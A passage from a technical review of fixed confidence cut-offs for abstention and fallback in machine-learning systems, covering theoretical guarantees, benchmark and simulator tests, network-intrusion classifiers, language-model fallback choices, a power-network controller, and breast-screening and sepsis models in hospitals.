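*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proves a guarantee without assuming any gap or any resemblance between the two sources. The algorithm takes labelled training examples and an equally large batch of unlabelled inputs from the new source, and it selects which inputs to reject only after processing both. The right answer for any input must be the same in training and in use, which excludes concept shift. The true rule must also belong to a known class of rules with finite VC dimension.

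The Rejectron algorithm first trains a classifier in the usual way. It then searches the same class of classifiers for another one that agrees with the first on the training examples but disagrees with it on many of the new inputs. It rejects the new inputs on which the two disagree. It repeats the search until no such classifier disagrees with the first on more than a small share ε of the new inputs.

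Few errors remain when Rejectron stops searching, because the true rule is one of the possible rivals. It belongs to the class and agrees with the classifier on the training examples. If the classifier were still wrong on more than ε of the new inputs, the true rule would disagree with it on those inputs and the search would continue. Rejectron also rejects very few familiar inputs, because it never rejects a training example and fresh familiar inputs are statistically like the training examples.

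This method can catch problems that no score for a single input could reveal. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of lung scans from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Each scan might look normal to a model trained on older scans, but together they would form a suspicious cluster. The method can also handle the 47 repeated errors on the drone's route, provided the full route is available before any decision is made.

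The theorem needs a lot of data to give a tight guarantee. For a class with VC dimension 10, and 100,000 examples of each kind, it gives 95% confidence that the share of new inputs both accepted and wrong is at most about 20%, and that the learner rejects at most about 10% of familiar inputs. With 10 million of each, the figures are 2.3% and 1.2%. A matching lower bound shows that the general rate cannot improve much, so halving these limits takes roughly four times the data. If even the best rule in the class errs on 1% of inputs, no learner can guarantee that errors and rejections together stay below a level proportional to the square root of 1%, which is 10%.

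When the sources differ completely, there is also no useful limit on how many new inputs the learner rejects. It may reject them all, which would ground a drone fleet. A hospital can process a day's scans as a batch and review the rejected ones, but a drone that meets a crane has no batch of crane pictures to compare. Its operator could still run the method overnight on recorded images and change the rule for the next day.

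### Guarantees from asking for help

Counting errors also assumes that they are recoverable. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study a learner for which one mistake may be irreversible. At each step it either acts or asks a mentor, who demonstrates the right action. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the chance of surviving the whole run is the product of these probabilities. The learner never observes them, so it can rely only on local generalisation, the assumption that an action the mentor took in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one.

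Their first theorem is that if the share of steps on which the learner asks for help falls towards zero, its worst-case chance of catastrophe approaches certainty, even though the mentor would have been perfectly safe. To prove this, they divide the possible inputs into many small sections and choose the safe action in each one independently. The learner can ask about only a few sections and has to guess in the rest. Each wrong guess adds little risk, but the risks accumulate. With a million steps, 10,000 sections and 100 questions, no wrong action in this construction carries more than a 1 in 20,000 risk of catastrophe, yet the chance of surviving the run is about four in a million.

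The positive theorem also assumes that the mentor's behaviour belongs to a known class that ordinary online learning can handle. For some classes, the inputs must also not be too concentrated. The learner keeps a weighted list of candidate policies and occasionally asks for help at random to update the weights. It also asks whenever the input is too far from every earlier input on which the mentor demonstrated the action the learner is about to take. The weights make mistakes rare, and the distance check limits the harm from each one. As the run gets longer, the learner's extra risk compared with the mentor and its rate of asking both approach zero.

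This guarantee also uses a fixed cut-off, because the distance that triggers a question stays the same for the whole run. But each answer adds an example from which to measure distance, whereas a drone that lands whenever its uncertainty exceeds 0.3 learns nothing from landing and will be no better prepared for the next crane. However, the theorem also assumes a mentor who can always answer in time and whose help is as safe as the mentor's own actions, and a drone in flight may not have one.

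The bound on extra risk can also shrink extremely slowly. If ten numbers describe each situation, it shrinks roughly as the run length to the power −1/21, so halving it takes about two million times as many steps, ignoring a logarithmic factor that makes the rate slightly worse. Actual performance could be much better than this bound.

### How often the bad cases occur

None of these theorems gives the probability of encountering the inputs that cause failures. *HalluPrism* constructs a deployment in which every accepted output is wrong, but its proof would hold even if no such deployment ever occurred. In the mixture calculation, the same cut-off has an error rate of 1.3% when one input in a hundred is unfamiliar and 60% when all of them are. The distance results are similarly limited, because a network may become overconfident only at distances that no real sensor reading reaches.

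Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors work reasonably well in practice because real data and benchmarks have helpful properties that the worst cases lack. That is plausible, but it may not hold for a particular drone. Its operator needs tests and operating records to find out how many inputs are unfamiliar, how many of those the cut-off accepts, and how many of the accepted outputs are wrong.

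## Tests of fixed cut-offs on benchmarks and simulators

Researchers have often tested uncertainty scores on unfamiliar inputs, but they have tested cut-offs much less. A typical benchmark averages results over every possible cut-off on the test data, which measures how well the score ranks inputs. An operator, however, has to pick one cut-off in advance and keep it when conditions change. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) remark in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that research often neglects the choice of a cut-off. Liang and colleagues study abstention under shift, but they also average over cut-offs and leave open how to assemble the calibration data. A few recent studies set a cut-off on one dataset and use it on another.

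### Scores on shifted data

Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, made one of the first large comparisons of uncertainty methods on data that differ from the training data. They rotated handwritten digits, corrupted photographs with blur and noise at five levels of severity, and also tested models of text and of clicks on adverts. Calibration generally worsened for every method as the shift from the training data grew. Dividing a network's raw scores by a constant fitted on validation data gave good probabilities on familiar inputs, but much of this benefit was lost on corrupted ones. Ensembles were the most robust. A cut-off calculated from costs by Chow's rule therefore becomes unreliable under such shifts, because the rule requires the stated probabilities to match the error rates.

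Abstention can also raise average accuracy while lowering it for some groups. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found this on five image and text datasets in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. In one dataset of waterbirds and landbirds, most waterbirds in the training pictures appear in front of water. A model can learn to rely on the background and then be confidently wrong about many waterbirds on land. In an invented example, a model gets 40 of 100 such birds right, and the cut-off blocks the 50 least confident answers, of which 25 are right. Only 15 of the remaining 50 are right, so accuracy falls from 40% to 30%. For two-class problems and a broad family of score distributions, Jones and colleagues prove that abstention raises a group's accuracy if it starts above 50% and lowers it if it starts below. A cut-off that reduced the error rate in validation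 can therefore increase it in use if a group that starts below 50% is rare in validation but common in use.

By 2022, several research fields were testing ways to catch a classifier's mistakes, each with its own evaluation rules. Jaeger and colleagues argue that these differences made the results hard to compare and that some of the rules were misleading. Studies of misclassification tested almost only on familiar data. Studies of out-of-distribution detection counted a detector as correct when it accepted a familiar image, even if the classifier had mislabelled that image. A method that alters the classifier also changes the set of mistakes it is tested on, so its detection score improves if it makes the classifier worse by adding mistakes that are easy to spot.

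Jaeger and colleagues therefore compared methods from all these fields by the error rate among accepted images, averaged over all cut-offs. None of the specialised methods beat the highest class probability across the whole range of shifts. Detectors built for unfamiliar images had an advantage mainly when the new images were of an entirely different kind. But the highest class probability still did not work well on shifted images. With a conventional image network trained on CIFAR-10, its averaged error was 0.6% on familiar photographs and 9.3% on corrupted ones. On tissue slides, the error rose from 1.0% to 14.3% when the slides came from a hospital absent from training.

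The study also found that the usual 32-bit arithmetic rounded a more accurate network's highest class probability to exactly 1 for about four in five CIFAR-10 images. These images all had a doubt score of exactly 0, so no cut-off could accept some of them and reject the others. Calculating with 64 bits reduced the share of such images to about 2% and raised the AUROC, which measures how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones, from 0.86 to 0.95.

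Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, compared 18 methods on 44 datasets. They fixed each cut-off in advance, using held-out data, so that the model would answer a chosen share of inputs (the coverage), from 99% down to 70%. This worked well on familiar test data. On problems with more than two classes, four methods never fell more than two percentage points short of the intended coverage. Reducing coverage from 99% to 70% cut the error rate on these problems by about a third for the best-ranked method, an ensemble scored by its average class probabilities.

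However, most of the methods blocked a disproportionate share of inputs from rare classes. Pugnana and colleagues tested 18 methods on seven two-class datasets where one class was rare. With 11 of them, the rare class's share of the accepted inputs at 70% coverage was less than half its true share. Two methods designed to avoid this imbalance succeeded. If the rare class is disease or pedestrians, the other methods leave the model answering mostly cases where neither is present.

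The unfamiliar inputs were images made of random pixels, all of which an ideal rule would reject. None of the 16 methods tested rejected them all on every dataset. The best, an ensemble scored by the entropy of its predictions, accepted 22% of the noise images on average, ranging from 46% when the cut-off was set for 99% coverage to 15% when it was set for 70%. On one dataset of tissue images, most methods accepted nearly all the noise. An ensemble with a different score, which was the best at catching ordinary mistakes on familiar data, accepted more of the noise, 35% on average. Random pixels are an extreme case that a working camera rarely produces, but the results show that a cut-off with the right coverage on familiar data can accept inputs that contain nothing to classify.

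Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, ask why real systems fall short of perfect abstention. Suppose a model is right on a share *a* of all inputs. A perfect score would rank every right answer above every wrong one, so the model could answer up to that share without any errors. At a higher coverage *c*, its accuracy would be *a*/*c*. A model that is right 80% of the time could reach 100% accuracy at 80% coverage and 89% at 90% coverage. The gap is the difference between this ideal and the accuracy actually achieved at the same coverage, and it satisfies

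gap ≤ label noise + model limits + ranking errors + sampling error + training error + shift.

The upper limit on the shift term is the largest difference that any function in a chosen class shows between its average on the training data and its average in use. For example, if one function in the class flags dark images, and their share rises from 5% to 40%, the limit is at least 0.35. The model might still work well on dark images, so the limit can be far above the actual loss. Calculating the limit also requires data from the new conditions.

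Rabanser and Papernot ran tests on a distorted artificial dataset, corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs and tissue slides from a new hospital. The gap between real and ideal performance widened as the shift became more severe. They compared the two at equal coverage, meaning the same share of inputs accepted, so the cut-off in effect moved with the data. A fixed cut-off can do worse, because the share of inputs it accepts may also change.

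### One cut-off on two sets of network traffic

Santillana (2026), in *VX-One*, tests whether one cut-off works across datasets. VX-One is a small neural network that classifies records of network traffic as normal activity or one of several families of attack. It abstains from naming a family when its highest class probability is below 0.5, or equivalently when its doubt score is above 0.5. By Chow's rule, this is the right cut-off if abstaining is half as bad as a wrong answer. That reasoning doesn't depend on the dataset, so the cut-off should work on any dataset for which the probabilities are right.

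Santillana used two public datasets of network traffic, UNSW-NB15 and CIC-IDS2017. For each family of attacks, he trained a neural network without that family and then tested it on the attacks he had left out. The right response was to abstain, because none of the network's classes was correct. The table gives averages over nine families in UNSW and seven in CIC.

| Cut-off on doubt | Abstention on unseen attacks, UNSW | Named as the wrong attack, UNSW | Abstention on unseen attacks, CIC |
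|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37.5% | 55.0% | about 0% |
| 0.01 | 97.3% | 0.7% | 17.8% |

On UNSW, abstention at the 0.5 cut-off ranged from 3% for one family to 92% for another, and an operator could raise it substantially by choosing a stricter cut-off. On CIC, even a cut-off of 0.01 left most unseen attacks unblocked. In five of the seven CIC families, the network gave the median attack a top class probability of at least 0.999, usually for normal traffic. The CIC averages are rough because one family had only one test record and another had five, but in each of the larger families the network abstained on at most 0.05% of records at the 0.5 cut-off. Boosted decision trees, a quite different kind of model, also abstained on almost no CIC records.

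The CIC network also has a separate output that estimates whether a record is an attack of any kind. This output ranked most unseen password-guessing attacks above normal traffic, with an AUROC of 0.97. For port scans, in which an attacker probes a machine for ways in, the AUROC was 0.43, which is worse than random guessing. A single record of a port scan looks much like ordinary traffic, and the pattern appears only across many records. A cut-off applied to one record at a time can't detect that pattern, a weakness Sinha and colleagues also describe for a camera that fails on image after image.

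A second experiment trained the network on earlier traffic and tested it on later traffic. Santillana reports that calibration error, the average difference between stated confidence and actual accuracy, rose from 0.04 to 0.40. The lower figure seems to come from the UNSW dataset and the higher one from the later CIC traffic, in which case comparing them does not isolate the effect of time. The contrast within CIC is larger, since calibration error was at most 0.001 when training and test records came from the same days. However, the later traffic also included port scans, which were absent from training, so the test records differed in kind as well as in date.

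Recalibrating on recent labelled traffic hardly helped with the port scans. Retraining on that traffic raised the AUROC for detecting them from 0.56 to as much as 0.84 but left the calibration error as high as before. Santillana also retrained the networks with labelled examples of the missing family, teaching them to spread their probability evenly over the known classes for those examples. At the same 0.5 cut-off, average abstention rose from 37.5% to 87.9% on UNSW but stayed at zero on CIC, although the separate attack output improved there. A fixed cut-off can become useful once a new attack has been identified and labelled, at least on some datasets, but it gives little protection while the attack is unknown.

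### Recognising an input and missing the fallback

Some systems include the fallback in the list of answers instead of using a separate monitor. In *Lost in the Fallback*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) study language models that pick one option from a fixed list, for example to send a customer's request to the right department. One option, such as "Other", covers requests that have no department of their own. The researchers gave each model the same request twice, once with the correct category among the options and once with a different category in its place, which made the fallback the correct choice.

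One model, Intern-Decision, correctly classified 329 of 500 questions in a separate task. On these 329, it chose correctly 97.9% of the time when the category had its own option, but only 23.1% of the time when it should have chosen the fallback. The fallback's description in this test was, in effect, "none of the other options". Listing the categories it covered instead raised its correct use across all 500 questions from 22.6% to 59.4%, though the two descriptions mean the same. Some errors persisted even when the researchers told a model the correct category. But another model, Kev, handled both versions correctly for at least 98% of banking requests when given only the category.

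The experiment shows that a model can classify an input and then fail to take the action that the classification calls for. An uncertainty score would miss this failure if the model were sure of its wrong choice. The experiment does not test detection under shift, because these questions were familiar.

Xie and colleagues then added a cut-off to the models' existing scores. The system would use the fallback whenever the fallback's score exceeded that of the best ordinary option by more than a set amount, chosen on separate data. With Intern-Decision and the "none of the other options" wording, correct use of the fallback rose from 22.6% to 75.6%, while needless use rose from 1.4% to 20.6%. They also applied a stricter test, counting only the questions that the system handled correctly in both versions and under both descriptions. The cut-off increased this number from 91 to 200 out of 500,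 close to the 205 that the best possible shared cut-off would have reached. A separate cut-off for each question could have reached 359.

That difference of 154 questions is a rare direct measurement of how much using a single cut-off for every question can reduce performance. It is an upper limit, because finding the best cut-off for each question required knowing the answers. A practical rule would have to predict the right cut-off from the question itself and would recover only part of the difference.

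The same study also moved cut-offs between datasets. The researchers set them with a conformal method so that the models would use the fallback needlessly on at most 5% of inputs. When calibration and test questions came from the same dataset, nine of the twelve combinations of model and dataset met this limit under both descriptions. When the questions came from different datasets, 19 of 48 comparisons exceeded it, and the worst reached 17.4%. This is expected, because the conformal guarantee assumes that calibration and test data are exchangeable. The limit covers only needless fallbacks, so a cut-off can meet it and still perform poorly. Even with calibration and test questions from the same dataset, one combination that met the limit handled only 3.6% of questions correctly in all four versions.

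### A cut-off that worked on a power network

*Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (Zhang, 2026) provides the best evidence for a fixed cut-off in these tests. Zhang simulated a local electricity network with 907 connection points, in which a learned controller sets the output of generators, batteries and other equipment. The uncertainty score measures how much an ensemble's predictions of the long-run results of the controller's next action differ. When the score reaches the cut-off, an optimiser takes over and calculates a setting within the network's limits.

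The controller's mistakes incurred a penalty for their simulated physical effects, mainly voltages outside their limits and overloaded lines. Zhang compared this penalty with that of a reference controller and called the excess the constraint-cost gap. With one cut-off, the system called the optimiser in 75.8% of test episodes, each a simulated day, and removed 94.0% of the gap in critical states. With a less cautious cut-off, it called the optimiser in 61.5% of episodes and removed 88.0%.

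Much of this success comes from how Zhang set the cut-off. Zhang simulated surges in demand, sudden losses of solar power and other disturbances, and kept the states in which the controller did much worse than the reference. The cut-off was the score that 90% of these critical states reached or exceeded. Zhang used this method rather than taking a high quantile of the scores on familiar data, which would not show whether the fallback fires when it is needed. Zhang also set the cut-off separately for each trained ensemble, because the raw scores of different ensembles are on different scales.

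The ensemble's score was also unusually well suited to the task. Standard detectors of unusual inputs were nearly as good at separating shifted days from familiar ones, with AUROCs of about 0.97 against 0.97 to 0.99 for the ensemble. But they were poor at ranking the shifted days by how much damage the controller did. Their rank correlation with the constraint-cost gap was between 0.04 and 0.11, against 0.46 for the ensemble, where 1 is a perfect ranking and about 0 is a random one. The ensemble's score measured disagreement about the results of an action, so it came closer than a score based on the input alone to the system-level monitoring that Sinha and colleagues had asked for.

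The third reason is that the fallback, an optimiser, was available in every state and reliably kept the network within its modelled limits, whereas a drone over a busy road has no equivalent fallback.

This result required handing 75.8% of days to the optimiser. If the optimiser removes the whole gap wherever it is used, handing over the same share of days at random would leave about 24% of the gap. Using the score to choose the days reduced that to 6%. This is a real improvement, but the learned controller, whose advantage is speed, worked without help on only a quarter of the days. Moving from the less cautious cut-off to the more cautious one added interventions on 14.3% of days and removed another 6% of the gap. An operator might readily accept the extra interventions if the optimiser needed only computing time, but refuse them if each one called out an engineer.

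### The experimenter's choice of shifts and costs

How often the optimiser would take over on a real network depends on how often the weather and demand resemble Zhang's disturbances. Simulations can't measure this, because the experimenter decides how many disturbed days to include. Image benchmarks have the same problem. When Jaeger and colleagues mixed photographs of house numbers into a CIFAR-10 test, the averaged error among accepted images was 43%, but that figure depends on how many of these photographs the test includes.

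Even with real data, the result can depend on how an experimenter divides the data into training and test sets. VX-One separated attacks from normal traffic in CIC almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.9999, when training and test records came from the same days. When the test records came from later traffic, its average AUROC was 0.73.

Most of these tests also treat all wrong labels as equally harmful. Santillana checked how much this matters by counting a missed attack as three times as bad as other errors. The rule with the least expected harm then differed from the ordinary cut-off on 13% of the UNSW validation records, and in every case it called for help where the cut-off let the network answer. A test that counted errors equally would therefore have made the ordinary cut-off look safer than it was.

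Unlike the image benchmarks, Zhang's experiment measures physical consequences, namely overloads and voltage violations, though only simulated ones. The image benchmarks leave an image out of the error count when the model abstains, whatever the fallback would have done. These benchmarks can therefore show that a model is confidently wrong or that a shift changes how often it abstains, but they cannot test whether stopping is safe. For example, a cut-off that grounded nearly every drone in a fleet could have a very low selective error even if half of the drones landed in dangerous places.

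## Fixed cut-offs in hospitals

Hospital records show how a cut-off behaves on the mix of patients that hospitals really see. However, hospital cut-offs usually apply to scores that indicate a patient's risk of disease, not how unsure the model is. For example, a breast-screening model gives each woman's X-rays a suspicion score, which should rise with the chance of cancer, and a sepsis model gives each patient a risk score.

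The same problem arises because hospitals apply a cut-off to different scores from the ones used to choose it. If a new X-ray machine raises every suspicion score, a fixed cut-off flags more healthy women, much as the fixed cut-off grounded the drone fleet at dusk. If the scores fall, the cut-off misses more disease. Suspicion scores also have no value that means "unfamiliar", so an image unlike any in the training data may score low, and the system will treat the woman as healthy. Hospital data are therefore good evidence on whether a shift can move all the scores at once, but weaker evidence on how well uncertainty scores detect strange inputs.

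### A preset cut-off in Scotland

In British breast screening, two people read each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays) and decide whether to recall her for further tests. An arbitrator or a panel settles disagreements. Several companies sell AI that could replace one of the readers. Researchers in Aberdeen tested one such product, Mia, on screening records from the Grampian region for 2016 to 2019. Mia gives each examination a score between 0 and 1, and was preset to recommend recall for scores of 0.1117 or above.

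On the 45,444 examinations kept for testing, that rule would have recalled 21,929 women, or 48.3%, while the actual service recalled 5.0%. Mia still ranked the women well, with an AUROC of 0.95 for separating those with cancer from those without, so the problem was that the cut-off was wrong for these images.

Mia's maker then calculated a local cut-off of 0.2938, using examples that included 200 confirmed cancers. This revealed that Mia's monthly recall rate had jumped on four of the X-ray machines, from between 8% and 13% to between 24% and 39%. The image files showed that each jump coincided with an upgrade to the X-ray machine's software. Mia had not changed, and the first human reader's recall rate showed no comparable jump. The upgrades happened at different times on different machines, so a change in the women attending is an unlikely explanation.

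The recall rate fell to 13.0% with separate cut-offs for images from before the upgrade (0.2712) and after it (0.4319). Mia then flagged 277 of the 303 cancers that screening had found, compared with 298 under the preset rule. Recalibration avoided 16,033 recalls, but Mia missed 21 more cancers, which is about 760 recalls avoided for each additional cancer missed. The first human reader caught 261 of the cancers and recalled 5.4% of women.

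Recalibration also needs a lot of data. Screening in Grampian found about eight cancers per 1,000 examinations, so a service would need about 25,000 examinations to collect 200 cancers. The records from after the upgrade contained so few cancers that the researchers had to add another 35. A small service might not collect enough cases before the next upgrade.

### A live run in London

Google's screening model had similar trouble on live images. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes a silent run, in which the model's output did not affect anyone's care, on 9,266 examinations at 12 London sites in the winter of 2023–24. The researchers had set a cut-off for each of the two screening services involved, using images from around 2016.

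After about two weeks, the model's recall rate was 11.3% at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers had wanted the model to exceed the human rate by no more than two percentage points, so they made both cut-offs stricter. The model's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%, against 4.7% for the human readers at both services, so the first service just met the target and the second missed it by more than three points. As in Grampian, the model's ranking was sound, with an AUROC of 0.98 both on the old images and in the live run.

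Kelly and colleagues attribute the shift to changes in the machines, the readers' habits and the mix of women over about eight years. In their older data, the model recalled 6.3% of women examined on the Hologic Lorad Selenia and 10.9% of those examined on its successor, the Selenia Dimensions. Grampian used the Selenia Dimensions too, and Mia's makers had also calibrated their product on the older machine. The newer machine may therefore have raised the scores of two unrelated AI products.

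The London researchers had to reset the cut-offs by recall rate, because nobody yet knew which women had cancer. But if cancer becomes more common among the women attending, recalls rise for a good reason, and a stricter cut-off will miss some of the additional cancers. Cancer was more common in the weeks after the reset, but the whole run included only 73 cancers found at screening, too few to tell whether the new cut-offs missed more cancers.

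### One cut-off for several machines

Scores rose in both British examples, but in a Swiss screening programme one make of machine produced much lower scores than the others, so the main danger was missed cancer. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) used ProFound AI to score 22,673 examinations from the canton of St Gallen on a scale of 0 to 100. They looked for the cut-off with the highest sum of sensitivity (the share of cancers flagged) and specificity (the share of healthy women not flagged). The best single cut-off for all machines was 23. They then found the best cut-off for each machine separately.

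| Machine | Median score | Women flagged at 23 | Screen-detected cancers flagged at 23 | Machine's own cut-off | Women flagged at own cut-off | Screen-detected cancers flagged at own cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 10 | 23.5% | 60 of 62 | 37 | 12.9% | 58 of 62 |
| GE | 8 | 22.7% | 18 of 20 | 30 | 17.2% | 18 of 20 |
| Philips | 3 | 5.0% | 21 of 33 | 16 | 8.4% | 25 of 33 |
| All | 7 | 18.6% | 99 of 115 | | 12.7% | 101 of 115 |

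The single cut-off flagged 86% of the cancers overall but missed more than a third of those on Philips machines. Separate cut-offs flagged nearly a third fewer women and found two more cancers. Some of that gain may be luck, because the researchers chose and tested the cut-offs on the same examinations. The Philips figures are also based on only 33 cancers, and the fall in detection compared with human readers was not statistically significant.

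Even with a cut-off set for Philips machines, the AI missed 8 of the 33 cancers imaged on them. A new cut-off cannot help much when the AI gives cancers and healthy tissue similar scores. Blum and colleagues suspect that the AI had seen too few Philips images in training, since most of its training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. They conclude that a programme may have to stop using an AI on some machines. The product was licensed for all three makes, and the programme's radiologists did not know at first that the scores differed.

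Choosing the "best" cut-off also involves an unstated judgement about how bad each kind of error is. Adding sensitivity to specificity counts one missed cancer as equal to about 173 needless flags, because the data contained 173 women without cancer for every woman with it. A programme that used its own weights for the two errors in the threshold formula could get a quite different cut-off.

A correction that suits a make of machine with one AI product may be wrong with another product. Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, tested three AI products on Swedish mammograms. When they set the cut-off using Philips images and applied it to GE images, cancer detection fell by 13% to 33%. When they did the reverse, detection rose by 11% to 33%, but false positives rose by 63% to 442%. A Philips cut-off was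 therefore too strict for GE images in Sweden, but would have been too lenient for them in St Gallen.

The mix of women screened also affects how well a cut-off works, even when the machines are the same. When Schurz and colleagues set the cut-offs using only women in their forties, false positives in the whole screening population more than doubled with all three products.

### A new version of the AI

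A fixed cut-off can still work after the AI is updated. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, ran two versions of a product called Transpara on the same 117,709 Norwegian examinations. Transpara sorts examinations into ten risk levels. The old version put 10.1% of examinations in the top level and the new one put 10.7% there, so a clinic that acted on the top level would have had nearly the same workload after the update. It would also have flagged 689 of the 737 cancers found at screening, up from 642. The developer seems to have scaled both versions so that roughly a tenth of examinations reach the top level.

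The totals were stable, but the new version of the AI would flag some different women. It moved 58 of the screen-detected cancers into the top level and 11 out of it. Both radiologists had found three of those 11 at least moderately suspicious. Among 200 interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds, 23 moved into the top level and 24 moved out. All the images came from one model of Siemens machine, so the study does not show what happens when the AI and the machine change together.

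### Where preset cut-offs worked

The main evidence for fixed cut-offs concerns Mia, the product that would have recalled nearly half the women in Grampian. In *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading*, Sharma, Ng and colleagues (2023) simulated screening with Mia as the second reader, using preset cut-offs, on 275,900 examinations from Britain and Hungary taken on machines from four manufacturers. For every manufacturer, the results were non-inferior to those of two human readers on recall rate, cancer detection and the other measures of accuracy, with a relative margin of 10%.

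The way the simulation settled disagreements partly explains this. If Mia disagreed with the first reader, the researchers used the decision that an arbitrator had made at the time. If there had been no arbitration, they used the human second reader's decision, which in those cases matched the first reader's. Mia therefore could not cause extra recalls by flagging women whom both human readers had cleared. The share of examinations needing arbitration rose from 3.3% to 12.3%, but Sharma and colleagues estimate that Mia would still have reduced the readers' total workload by 30% to 45%.

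This cannot be the whole explanation, because Mia's own decisions were also much steadier than in Grampian. It wrongly flagged 10% to 11% of healthy women at the three British centres, which each used a different make of machine, compared with 48% in Grampian. A likely reason is that nobody had evaluated Mia on the Selenia Dimensions before. Sharma and colleagues set their cut-offs using other patients, but not necessarily other sites or machines. They also combined results over ten years, or over 2015 alone, which could hide a jump like the one after the Grampian upgrades.

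Commercial interest is another possible influence. Mia's maker employed 11 of the authors during the study or afterwards, although an outside contractor carried out the main statistical analysis. The two results are still compatible, because a preset cut-off can work on machines from four manufacturers and fail on the next one. A clinic can find out whether the cut-off works on its own machines only by testing the AI on its own images.

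### The Epic sepsis alert

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, an American maker of hospital-records software, released a model in 2018 that calculates a sepsis score for each patient every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it, and many set it to alert staff when the score reached 6 out of 100.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. At a cut-off of 6, the model produced alerts in 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis, or 67%. Only about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis. Unlike in Grampian, moving the cut-off would not have solved the problem, because the model was poor at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those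 without it (AUROC 0.63).

Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) got a different result with the same cut-off of 6 in the emergency departments of two Houston hospitals (*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*). It produced alerts in 4.9% of visits and caught 14.7% of sepsis cases within a six-hour window. The two studies defined and timed sepsis differently, so differences between the patients do not fully explain the different results.

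Timing also explains part of the dispute between Epic and its critics. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) gives a pooled AUROC of 0.65, whereas Epic had reported a range of 0.76 to 0.83. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic used billing codes to define sepsis, which the Michigan researchers considered too imprecise. The university's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later Michigan study of 77,000 patients, in which the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when scores from the whole stay were counted. Some of those scores came after doctors had begun to suspect sepsis, and the model used antibiotics as an input, so some of its apparent accuracy may have reflected what the doctors were already doing.

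In 2022, Epic released a rebuilt sepsis model that each hospital can tune on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the tuned model at four health systems and found AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92. The cut-off needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at the University of Michigan, 29 at Oregon Health & Science University, 35 at MetroHealth and 37 at Emory. If all four had used 35, Michigan and Oregon would have caught fewer than 60%.

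Choosing a separate cut-off for each hospital equalised the share of sepsis cases caught, but the false-alarm rates still differed. At 60% sensitivity, the new model flagged 17% of patients without sepsis at Michigan and 4% at MetroHealth. The model may work better where more patients arrive with sepsis already developing, since sepsis that begins in hospital is harder to predict.

The apparent burden of false alerts also depends on what the researchers count. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026), 14.5% of the patients the new model flagged at a cut-off of 25 had sepsis. When the researchers counted every score above 25 as a separate alert, only about 4% of the alerts were correct.

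### Alerts during the first wave of COVID-19

In spring 2020 the mix of patients changed abruptly while the cut-off stayed at 6. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts three weeks before and three weeks after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients with an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. The hospitals had 35% fewer patients by then, partly because they had cancelled planned operations, but daily alerts still rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363.

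Cancelled operations can explain only part of this. If none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the same 953 alerts among the remaining 6,634 patients would have given a rate of 14%, not 21%. The rest of the increase must have come from sicker patients or from the model mistaking COVID-19 for sepsis. Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so we cannot tell these two causes apart from their data. Even correct alerts might not have helped, because hospitals had designed their response to sepsis around bacterial infections.

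The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020, after nurses reported that there were too many. Each alert takes a nurse's time, and the number of alerts rose just as many of the remaining patients needed more care.

### Actual and simulated harm

The cut-offs tested in the breast-screening studies did not affect any woman's care. Human readers made the actual decisions in Grampian, London and St Gallen, and they had already found the 12 Philips cancers that the single cut-off missed. In practice, a person would review the AI's flags before any woman was recalled, so flagging 48% of examinations would add a huge amount of reading but would not necessarily lead to recalling nearly half of all women.

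Staff did receive the sepsis alerts, and one hospital switched them off because there were too many. None of these studies measured whether patients were harmed because busy nurses overlooked a true alert. Doctors could still recognise sepsis themselves in the 1,709 cases without an alert, so a missing alert does harm mainly if staff take it as reassurance. Wong, Otles and colleagues found 183 septic patients whom the model flagged and who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 hospital stays with an alert. This count is a more direct measure of what the alerts could add.

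Switching alerts off could also lead to more deaths. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (2024) combined 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death where hospitals had introduced alert systems. This association across many different systems does not show that any particular cut-off was a good one.

With old records, researchers can apply several cut-offs to the same patients and count exactly how many each one flags. The records are less reliable for counting errors, because they contain only the disease that doctors eventually diagnosed. If both readers miss a cancer and the AI flags it, the flag counts as a false alarm until another doctor finds the cancer. In the Swedish data, radiologists appeared to catch 93% of the cancers diagnosed within a year, but 54% of those diagnosed within three years.

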